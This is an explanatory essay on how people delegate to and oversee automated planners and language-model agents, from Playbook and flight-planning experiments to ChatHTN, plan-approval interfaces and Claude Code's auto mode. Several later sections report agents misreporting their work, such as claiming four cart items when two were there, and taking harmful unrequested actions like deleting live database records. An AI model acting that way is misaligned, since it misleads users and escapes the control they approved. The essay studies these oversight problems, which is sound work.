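Playbook lets someone supervising several unmanned vehicles call a compound task by name, much as a coach calls a play without telling each player where to run. The operator can either let the program decide how to break down the task, called a "play", or restrict how it does so. *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* argues that this requires a hierarchical model of the tasks that supervisor and subordinates share, so that the supervisor can delegate at any level.

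Christopher Miller, in the workshop volume edited by Ferguson and colleagues, lists five things a supervisor can hand down. At the clinic, they might look like this:

| What the dispatcher gives | Example | What the subordinate must do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Sixty people at the port by 12:00 | Achieve it by any available means |
| A plan | Use Road | Follow it, whatever the outcome |
| Something to avoid | Don't fly the two patients with collapsed lungs | Avoid it |
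| Something to include | Stop at the pharmacy on the way | Include it |
| A policy | Saving time matters more than saving fuel | Get the best result by that standard |

In the first four cases, the subordinate must also report if the order is impossible. The difference between a goal and a plan matters when things go wrong. For example, if the dispatcher has ordered Road and the ship leaves early, the trucks still drive to the port.

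Miller's prototype for unmanned combat aircraft let operators specify only plans and things to include. One of its three plays was "Airfield Denial", an attack on an enemy airfield. In the task model, this play consists of a flight in, an attack and a flight out, and may also include suppressing air defences. The operator has to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, and can then press "Finish Plan" to have the planner work out the rest. A plan for several aircraft can take as few as five selections.

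She can also go into more detail, for instance by choosing whether the aircraft fly in formation or dispersed. At each level, the planner offers only the options that are currently feasible. When she hands over her partial plan, the planner keeps her choices and expands the remaining tasks until the aircraft's control software can execute them. If her choices leave no workable plan, the planner reports that.

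Each choice also leaves the planner fewer ways to avoid such a failure. Suppose the target is 500 km from the base and some aircraft can fly only 900 km, which isn't enough for the round trip. If the operator picks one of these, the planner can only report that the fuel will run out, whereas it could have used an aircraft with a longer range if she had left the choice open.

### Capture the flag

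In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple form of Playbook in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. One person supervised up to eight robots against an opponent with the same number. Depending on the interface, participants could call automated plays, steer the robots by setting waypoints, or do both.

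In the first of three experiments, the Playbook-style interface raised the success rate and shortened the missions against an opponent that was unpredictably offensive or defensive. In the second, participants did best when they could use both plays and waypoints, but they reported a slightly higher workload. The third compared eight interfaces, which differed in how abstract an order could be and whether it could go to several robots at once. Flexible interfaces worked better with four robots, but this advantage disappeared with eight.

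Plays and waypoints probably complement each other because a play suits the situation its author had in mind, and the operator can take over when the opponent does something else. With eight robots, she has half as much time for each and may rarely be able to take over. But the number of opponents also doubled, which made the game harder, so the result doesn't show that flexibility generally stops helping at eight vehicles. An evacuation moves more slowly, so a dispatcher might be able to give detailed orders to more than eight trucks.

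RoboFlag also tested only part of what Playbook was meant to do. A play in the game was an automated behaviour that participants could use or bypass. Unlike the operator planning an airfield attack, they had no choice of methods for carrying it out.

### When the computer proposes a route first

A program that proposes a plan saves the operator work, but the proposal may also affect how she judges the alternatives. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied this with 30 airline pilots, who had to decide how to route flights around storms. Ten pilots used each version of the software:

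- With the sketching version, the pilot drew a route, and the program worked out its fuel use, arrival time and best altitudes.
- With the request version, he could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- With the automatic version, he could do all of this, but the program had already suggested a route that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

The program treated the weather forecast as certain. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, it therefore suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms, although summer storms in Texas can grow quickly and close such a gap. A western route was better. On a flight east from Portland, the suggested route passed close to a storm but was reasonable.

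| Version | Chose the computer's route from Portland | Chose the poor eastern route to San Antonio |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Request | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

(Pilots with the sketching version never saw the computer's routes, so those in the first row drew the same route themselves.)

The pilots who chose the poor route did more than accept the computer's suggestion. On the San Antonio flight, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who could only sketch routes and three of those with the request version. Several considered a western route but rejected it only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near the end. They then chose the computer's route without considering how the storms beside it might develop. One later said he would have preferred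 the western route.

The Portland flight suggests why drawing a route helped. Pilots who drew the route one leg at a time had to zoom in on the point where the shortest route turned towards the storm. This led several to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong, and six of the ten flew farther north to be safe. Most pilots who received a finished route looked at it on the national map and thought it was fine.

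With the request version, the route depended on how much turbulence and rain the pilot said he would accept. If he asked for none, the program gave him the eastern route between the thunderstorms, and if he allowed a little of each, it gave him the western one. The program applied these limits only to the forecast, so the stricter request was not necessarily safer.

Designers often find the San Antonio result the most interesting, but it is statistically weak. If the software made no difference, a gap at least as large as one pilot against four would appear about 30% of the time. Reliably detecting a real difference of that size would take 30 to 40 pilots per version. The Portland difference is much harder to explain by chance (p < 0.004), though the pilots who followed the computer there came to no harm.

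*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, a follow-up, describes a repeat of the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, about nine per version. Pooling them with the pilots would give only about 19 people per version, which is still a small sample for a question like this.

Some pilots also chose poor routes when they worked without suggestions. On a third flight, four of the ten pilots who could only sketch went south around a storm, into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel than going north. Three pilots with the sketching version hadn't looked at the wind map. On the San Antonio flight, one pilot drew a route around the entire storm system that used 24% more fuel than the western route. Another drew the poor eastern route himself because he picked each waypoint separately and never compared the two directions as a whole.

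Layton and colleagues suggested that the program could instead show the best route on each side of a storm, so the pilot would have to compare them. This is close to a menu of methods, with "north" and "south" in place of Road and Air. They didn't test this idea, and they warned that pilots might consider only the routes on the menu and miss a better one.

### Adjusting goals instead of choosing actions

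Another way to leave out detail is to let people change what the plan should achieve. In *Mixed-Initiative Goal Manipulation* (2007), Cox and Zhang compared two ways of presenting planning to users. The first presents it as a search, in which users chain actions together, forwards from the current situation or backwards from the goal. In the second, users see a picture of the situation, assign resources to goals, and change the goals until the resources are sufficient. The program may still search for actions, but users don't have to know how the search works.

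The dispatcher at the clinic, whose only aircraft would finish five minutes late, could spend a long time rearranging flights. If she looked at the goal instead, she might sooner think to ask whether the ship can wait.

Cox and Zhang found that many users did better when they adjusted goals than when they worked with individual actions. That is encouraging for people who know what they want but not how a planner works, though it doesn't mean that most operators would do better. In the workshop volume edited by Ferguson and colleagues, Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens complain that evaluations of such systems mostly aim to show that they can help, and rarely explain when or how. Cox and Zhang's result also doesn't directly cover choosing a method, which lies somewhere between setting goals and choosing actions, since a dispatcher who picks Air doesn't have to string flights together herself.

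Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2024) applied a similar idea to programming robots. In their system, Polaris, people specify the goals a robot should achieve and can leave out how it achieves them. Bonasso and Boddy made the same distinction when they compared spacewalk methods written as goals with methods written as actions.

### Eight army pilots and three drones

In *Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence on the Planning and Execution*, Strenzke (2019) reports an experiment from the Bundeswehr University in Munich that used a more demanding task. Eight German Army helicopter pilots took turns commanding simulated missions to carry troops into hostile territory. While a colleague flew the helicopter, the commander planned the work of three drones that photographed the route ahead. Each mission lasted 30 to 45 minutes and included a threat to a landing site and a new order partway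 through. Each pilot commanded one mission with a planning assistant and one without.

The commander entered tasks for the drones one at a time on a map. In the background, the planner tried to complete his plan without changing the tasks he had entered. If its version included something he had left out, the assistant could suggest that single task. It could also propose a complete new plan. Afterwards, the pilots rated both kinds of help from −3 to +3:

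| Statement | Single task | Complete plan |
|---|---|---|
| It made sense | +1.7 | +0.3 |
| It reduced my workload | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| It made us more efficient | +1.2 | 0 |

These pilots seem to have liked small pieces of help best, as MAPGEN's operators did, whereas CADET's officers came to prefer generating the whole plan. However, only four pilots rated the complete plans, and their ratings varied widely. Some of those plans contained obvious detours, so the pilots may have objected more to the quality of the plans than to their size.

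The assistant didn't significantly change pilots' overall workload or how well the drones scouted the route, measured for example by how long the helicopter flew over ground they hadn't photographed. Pilots felt less time pressure with the assistant (8.3% on the workload scale, compared with 13.7%, p = 0.03), but time pressure was only one of six parts of the workload questionnaire. If Strenzke tested all six and the total, there was roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one result would look this strong by luck.

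Pilots also knew more about what the drones were doing when they had the assistant (p = 0.03), though they already knew a lot without it. But all the missions with the assistant took place in southern Germany and all those without it in the north. The colleague flying the helicopter also had an assistant, whose settings changed at the same time. Either of these differences might have affected the results. In later simulator experiments with military pilots, more automation improved performance but reduced the pilots' awareness of the situation.

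### Good plans with bad scores

Strenzke also compared plans that kept the pilots' drone tasks with plans that the program made without them. The program scored each plan, with lower scores being better. Its best plans averaged about 4,542 with the pilots' tasks and 9 without them, which suggests that the pilots made the plans much worse.

But the pilots usually sent two drones along the main route and one along an alternative, in case the main route turned out to be dangerous. The program could not represent that risk, so its own plans concentrated the drones on the main route. Strenzke gives this as one likely reason the pilots' plans scored worse. The flight planner similarly treated the forecast as certain, so in both experiments people knew about a risk that the program's score left out.

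Sometimes the program's plan made no sense to the crew. On some missions, a second squad of soldiers needed transport, but the program planned for them to walk. The developers had heavily penalized walking, but the program hadn't found a plan with a lower penalty in time. They later fixed this by limiting how far troops could march. Strenzke notes that an HTN planner could have been told to try the helicopter first. His planner could also have accepted the instruction "take these troops in this helicopter" and planned the rest, but the pilots had no way to enter it on their screens.

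The crews accepted 14 of the assistant's 17 proposals, which Strenzke takes as a sign that the proposals were good. But he also saw some pilots reject most suggestions, even useful ones, while others accepted poor ones. An acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of quality unless someone also judges the proposals independently.

The pilots' answers also give evidence about whether a hierarchy matches the way people plan. They agreed most strongly that they planned around critical decisions, such as which landing site to use (+1.8 on the same scale). They agreed only weakly that they planned from the top down (+0.5), and on average they didn't want to enter drone plans that way (−1.0). A planner for these pilots might therefore work better if it put the choice of landing site first, wherever that choice comes in the hierarchy.

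They also wanted more help when time was short. On average, they were willing to wait 113 seconds for the first plan but only about 35 seconds for a new one in hostile territory. They saw some use for an assistant when replanning (+0.4) but not when making the first plan (−0.5).

### From the simulator to the job

In the volume edited by Ferguson and colleagues, Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens argue that results carry over best to jobs and operators similar to those in the experiment. By that standard, the two studies with professional pilots are more useful for aviation than for running an evacuation, and RoboFlag is the least similar to either. The percentages are unlikely to carry over at all. For example, four of ten pilots chose a poor route in one storm that the researchers had picked because the program handled it badly, but in everyday use the figure would depend on how often such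 storms occur.

More experience could also change the results. The airline pilots had about an hour and a half of training, and the army crews had two days. With months of practice, a pilot might learn that the program ignores uncertainty and start checking for it. Or he might see so many good routes that he stops looking closely, which would make the rare bad one more dangerous. Experiments this short can't show which would happen.

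The explanation for the pilots' choices may generalize better than the numbers, because Layton and colleagues recorded what the pilots said and looked at as they worked. Drawing the route made pilots look at where it passed the storm. A dispatcher choosing between Road and Air may never look at the bridge unless the program shows it to her at that point.

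## Can people steer language-model agents by choosing and approving their plans?

In most of the planners described so far, experts wrote the methods in advance. A language model can write a decomposition on the spot. If it also has tools for running commands, editing files or using websites, it can carry out the plan itself and is called an agent. The clinic dispatcher might welcome a model's help, because no stored method sends thirty people by road and thirty by air, and a model could write one in seconds.

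She would also lose some protection. Air includes a task for weighing the baggage because its author knew the regulations. A model may include that task in one plan and omit it from the next. If its plan is ordinary text, the step "drive to the port" may come without the precondition "bridge open", so a program has no condition to check. That may leave only the model that wrote the plan to check it.

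On the other hand, a language model doesn't need anybody to label the methods. It has learned from its training that helicopters fly, so it could still apply the doctor's advice about her two patients if a label were missing. But it might misinterpret the advice or not follow it, whereas a planner with correct labels removes the forbidden methods from its search.

### Asking a model when no method works

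One way to keep some of the protection is to use a model only where the library has no method for a task. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2025) describe such a planner in *ChatHTN*. It queries OpenAI's ChatGPT at these points, with no person involved, whereas SiN, which two of them had worked on earlier, queried its operator.

ChatHTN plans much as SHOP does. When none of the stored methods for a compound task leads to a plan, it prompts ChatGPT to break the task down, given the current situation and the available actions. It then prompts ChatGPT again to rewrite the answer using only those actions.

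The planner then has to check the answer. In ChatHTN, unlike in the formalism that Behnke and colleagues use, every compound task has stated effects. After the subtasks of a task t, the planner inserts an artificial action called a verifier:

preconditions of verifier(t) = effects of t

The verifier changes nothing, but the planner can't continue past the verifier unless t has achieved its effects. Suppose the move should leave all 60 people at the port, and ChatGPT breaks it into four flights of 12 people each. Those flights bring only 48 people to the port, so the planner rejects the decomposition.

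Muñoz-Avila and colleagues were surprised that methods written by experts also needed verifiers. These methods gave correct plans on their own but sometimes failed when ChatGPT had written another part of the plan. For example, if ChatGPT's version of "assemble" gathers only 58 people, Road could execute every step correctly and still leave two behind.

With the verifiers in place, the researchers call ChatHTN provably sound, which means that every plan it returns achieves the tasks it was given. This guarantee is narrower than it may sound:

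- It covers only the effects that somebody has stated. If "baggage weighed" isn't among them, ChatGPT can leave out the weighing.
- The planner checks each task's effects when that task ends, so a later task can undo them.
- The checks use the program's own record of the situation, so they can't detect that a bridge has closed since somebody last updated it.

The dispatcher's split between road and air would also be unavailable if the bridge were open, because road would work and the planner would never query ChatGPT for anything else.

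The researchers tested ChatHTN on one problem in each of three domains: moving packages, household cleaning, and search and rescue. They removed methods from the library, one at a time or all the methods for one task, and allowed up to five runs per test. In eight of the 40 results they list, ChatHTN needed no help from ChatGPT. In another 27, it produced a plan on the first run with ChatGPT's help, and in the other five it took two to five runs. ChatHTN also correctly found no plan for the three problems the researchers had made unsolvable.

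These tests support the claim that the verifiers catch ChatGPT's mistakes. They are weaker evidence of how well a model fills gaps in an unfamiliar library, because planning researchers have used domains like the ones tested for years, and ChatGPT may have seen many similar plans in training. The tests also used GPT-4 Turbo, and a current model would probably need fewer attempts.

*Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) describes a follow-up that turns each of ChatGPT's decompositions into a general method for later problems. In two domains, this reduced the number of calls to ChatGPT, and the planner solved at least as many problems as before. But if ChatGPT leaves out the baggage weighing once, the omission can become permanent, because the library may gain a method without that step. An operator can't tell that no expert wrote that method.

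### Turning corrections into methods

*HierarchiCraft* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts a person back into the process. The work began with a study of ten people using three existing agents for jobs such as shopping and travel planning. The most common error was an agent misreporting what it had done. One agent reported putting four items in a shopping cart that contained only two. Corrections didn't always help. An agent that should have booked a hotel for 4–12 July chose 9–12 July and, after a correction, 4 July to 12 August.

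In HierarchiCraft, a language model writes an outline, and the program converts it into methods with explicit preconditions. The user sees the resulting hierarchy before anything happens and can approve it at any level, or pause it later. She can correct it in three ways:

- She can pick another decomposition from a ranked list. This also raises that method's score for similar situations.
- She can describe a new method in ordinary language, which the program translates and stores.
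- She can edit, reorder or replace steps on the screen.

The program checks whether the current situation meets the preconditions of each method and edit. If the bridge is closed and Road requires it to be open, Road won't appear in the list. Zhou and colleagues don't describe anything like ChatHTN's verifiers, which test whether a finished decomposition has achieved its task.

| | ChatHTN | HierarchiCraft |
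|---|---|---|
| Who fills a gap in the library | ChatGPT | A language model, then the user |
| Checked before a step | The action's preconditions | The method's preconditions |
| Checked after a task | All the effects stated for it | No such check described |
| Left to people | Stating every effect that matters | Noticing wrong or missing preconditions |

Storing a correction is useful only if the program stores the right lesson. Suppose the dispatcher picks Air because the road is icy, but the library doesn't record ice. The program raises Air's score, and in June it may recommend Air even though the road is no longer icy. She can prevent this by adding a precondition, but only if she realizes that the program didn't record her reason.

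According to the paper's abstract, a comparative evaluation showed better understanding, oversight and confidence. But the paper contains no results from that evaluation, so HierarchiCraft is best treated as a promising design.

### Editing an agent's plan

More widely used interfaces show people the plan as text. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an open-source agent with a plan editor. In its example, an employee booking a shuttle corrects the booking link and the pick-up point in the plan, takes over the agent's browser to choose a different seat, and later approves the payment. She steers the task at three levels of detail, but only the payment approval is required.

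*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for scientists that puts the plan in a shared document. The researcher and the agent plan and carry out steps there together, and can alternate between the two. A scientist could have the agent search for papers, look at what it found, and then change the next step. MAPGEN's operators built their plans in a similar way, except that the scientist also sees real results as she goes.

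Coding agents offer a simpler choice. Anthropic's Claude Code has a plan mode, in which it proposes what to do before changing any files, and the programmer accepts or rejects the proposal. Aleinikov (2026) points out in *Claude Code Modes Compared* that plan mode only blocks edits. This gives the programmer time to read the plan, but it doesn't make the agent follow it later.

In all three, the person reviews one plan at a time. She can ask for alternatives, and a model will usually write some, but the model selects which ones to mention, and they may differ only trivially, as Myers found with randomly generated holidays. If she edits the plan's text, the agent or another program has to recheck the times and resources. Without that check, if the dispatcher changes "two aircraft" to "one aircraft", somebody has to notice that the last group will now miss the ship.

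### An experiment with six everyday tasks

Whether involving people helps depends partly on the stage at which they take part. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. An agent wrote a plan of numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated service, such as a bank. Everyone did the same six tasks. The researchers varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they could correct each action, which made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

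The table gives the percentage of correct results, on average and for the three tasks where involvement made a statistically significant difference.

| What participants could change | All six tasks | Exchanging currency | Setting alarms | Trip to Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| Actions only | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| Plan only | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Plan and actions | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

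The overall differences were not significant, but the individual tasks suggest why involving people helps in some cases and hurts in others. In the currency task, the agent's plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step. People could fix this only by editing the plan, and few succeeded. In the alarm task, the original plan was correct, so edits could not improve it but could make it worse. In the travel task, the plan was also correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request, and people could catch that mistake only during execution.

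Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. The researchers called this trust calibrated if people trusted plans with the top rating and distrusted all others. Their trust was calibrated about half the time in all four groups, so editing plans didn't make them better at judging plans.

This measure can be unfair to participants. It counted them as wrong if they trusted the plan for paying a credit card bill, which was rated only 3 out of 5 but led to a correct result in 78% of fully automatic runs. The currency plan is a clearer case of misplaced trust. It never worked without editing, yet between 80% and 89% of the participants who couldn't edit it trusted it. The researchers suggest that people trusted the plans because the plans were neatly structured and covered most of what the task asked for.

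People who could edit the plan also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and were less confident in the plan. The trust results give no sign that they lost confidence mainly in bad plans, which would have been an advantage.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was old even in 2025, and a current agent could easily make two transactions in one step. The percentages therefore don't apply to today's agents. The pattern is more likely to last, because a person who reviews only the plan can't correct an error that appears when the agent acts. The participants also rewrote steps rather than choosing between methods. Choosing between two correct plans would have given them less opportunity to introduce errors.

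### How often people say no

Programmers now make a great many decisions like these. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of these requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. By August the figure was 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, according to Anthropic's announcement, as reported in Vonk's *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026).

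So users rejected plans about 13 times as often as single actions. One likely reason is that plans come up less often and raise questions people have opinions about, such as which part of a program to change. The difference may also arise because people who ask for a plan already intend to review it, or because some rejections are only requests to add something. A user who sends a plan back three times before accepting it produces a rejection rate of 75%.

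The rate also doesn't show whether people reject the right plans. *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes how Anthropic tested this for single commands. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for coding tasks. Partway through, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped it. The proportion was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after more than 50 requests.

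Anthropic tested the same commands in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. That model stopped 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers had allowed. It allowed only six that the testers had stopped.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and may have cared less about its files than about their own. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. But either factor would struggle to explain a gap this large, and the fall during a session fits the company's account of fatigue. The experiment doesn't show that people review plans equally badly. Testing that would require giving people a deliberately flawed plan, and the currency task suggests that many would miss the flaw.

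Many users had already stopped reviewing individual actions. According to the same article, 25% of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written standing rules letting certain commands run without asking. Of those users, 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files. Like Myers's advice, which depended on labels, these rules depend on the names of commands, but they loosen control, whereas her advice tightened it.

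Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the default for new sessions in the terminal and in a popular code editor. Auto mode makes an independent check possible because the model that reviews an action isn't the one that proposed it. But the same company makes both models, so they may miss the same problems. A check for danger would also allow a safe action that the user would consider a poor way to do the job.

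Outside Anthropic, *SWE-chat* (2026) collects about 18,000 coding sessions from public software projects, up to early September. Users corrected, rejected or reported a failure in response to 45.7% of the Claude Code turns that the researchers analysed. Only 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in the saved version of the project. So programmers reject a lot of work, but much of this steering happens after the agent has acted. With code, the delay often does little harm because people can discard what they don't want, but the dispatcher can't undo an evacuation that has already happened.

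### Does the agent do what the person approved?

A traditional planner's finished plan lists primitive actions, so any departure from it is easy to see. An agent's plan is usually less exact. For example, a person might approve "repay the card from savings", and the model later decides which account, which card and how much.

He and colleagues measured how often this goes wrong. In 717 runs, the plan had the top rating, meaning that it covered everything in the task and gave all the necessary details. The result was still wrong in 235 of those runs, or about a third. In 48.9% of the failures, the agent chose the right action but got a detail such as an amount or a date wrong. In 48.5% it failed to produce a valid action, and in the other 2.6% it chose the wrong action. Someone who compared the plan with a list of action names would therefore have missed the error in about half of the failures.

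A weak model made these mistakes. A strong model can depart from a plan in other ways, such as by doing extra things it considers helpful. In sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic looked for harmful actions that users hadn't clearly asked for. It found such actions, about as severe as deleting records from a live database or worse, in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model did the grading, and the sessions weren't a random sample, so neither figure is the rate for ordinary use. People may also have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Still, approving each action didn't always keep agents within what people had asked for.

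He and colleagues counted wrong results and Anthropic counted harmful actions, so neither measurement quite answers the question. An agent could abandon the approved method, get a good result another way, and appear in neither count. A direct test would compare the approved steps with the executed ones and ask users whether they would have accepted each difference.

She would want the agent to depart from the approved plan in some cases. If the bridge closes after she approves Road, an agent that follows the plan will drive to a closed bridge. Miller's distinction between delegating a goal and delegating a plan applies here, because the agent needs her reason for approving Road. If she approved it as the quickest way to the port, the agent may switch to Air, but not if she approved it because two patients can't fly. PASSAT's overrides didn't record that reason, but she could add it to a plain-text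 plan in one line when she approves it.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

The amount of work that agents do for each human approval is growing quickly. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model, he supervised the port of about 535,000 lines by himself in 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.

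That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, too many for him to approve line by line. Reading for ten hours a day, he would have had to read 81 lines a minute. At a more realistic 500 lines an hour, reading the original code once would have taken 1,070 hours, or more than six months of full-time work.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, highlights some of Sumner's techniques: workflows that changed as the job went on, trial runs, and adversarial review, in which reviewers try to find fault with the work. A trial run lets a supervisor judge a method on a small sample before the agents apply it to everything. If 20 converted files all mishandle errors in the same way, the supervisor can correct the instructions before the agents repeat the mistake in thousands more.

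Sumner also chose the method, and no later review could have replaced that choice. Bun had a long list of crashes, and instead of continuing to fix them one by one, he decided to rewrite Bun in another language. That decision determined what the agents would do for the next 11 days.

Porting a program suits this kind of supervision unusually well because, unlike an evacuation, it starts from an old version that shows what the new one should do, and tests can compare the two.

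Models are completing longer tasks of other kinds too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measure the length of task that a model completes half the time. They define a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to do it. On tasks with answers that a program can check, the best public models reached up to 27 hours in November 2026, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

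The growth rate is more certain than the length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long people take could shift the lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours could become anything from 12 to 62.

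If somebody approves one step for every five minutes of human work, a 27-hour task needs 324 approvals. Anthropic's testers were missing about 95% of dangerous commands after 50 approvals. If the trend continues for a year, the 27-hour task length would grow about tenfold, and each decision would have to cover ten times as much work for a person to make no more decisions than today.

### A few large decisions

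The practical argument for having people choose how an agent does a task at only a few high-level points is that their attention is limited, and they seem to use more of it on a plan than on the fortieth permission request. Agents are also useful because they can work for long stretches without interruption. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, and warns that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

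People may also still add most to the high-level decisions. METR included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction or a way to evacuate a clinic is closer to those tasks than to writing code that a test can check. But models are improving at judgment too, so this part of the argument may not last. Even so, an operator's authority to decide whether patients should fly doesn't depend on her making that decision better than a model would.

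The case against is that a high-level choice can miss what matters. The decision between Road and Air doesn't mention the fuel reserved for the medicine flight, three levels further down. In the travel task, the plan was right and the itinerary was wrong. *SWE-chat* has a similar warning about code. When agents wrote nearly everything, each thousand added lines contained 3.8 times as many security weaknesses as when people wrote the code themselves. A programmer could choose a sensible design for a login page and never see the line that lets strangers in. (The projects where people leave everything to an agent may also differ in other ways, so the method of working may not explain the whole gap.)

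More frequent approvals are a poor solution to this, because the testers stopped so few dangerous commands. Automatic checks can handle part of the problem, but only if somebody thought of the right check beforehand. For example, a verifier can count the people at the port, and a security scanner can check every line for common weaknesses.

For anything else, the agent has to come back to the person when it finds something that could change her decision. Suppose the dispatcher has approved Air, and the agent finds that the only fuel belongs to the medicine flight. It could take the fuel and still be following the plan, but she would want it to ask first, since she may know how badly the village needs the medicines. In the sessions that *SWE-chat* analysed, agents asked for clarification in 3.4% of turns, while users pushed back in nearly half. Some of that pushback was probably about mistakes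 that no question would have prevented, but the difference suggests that agents often went ahead when a short question would have let the user choose.
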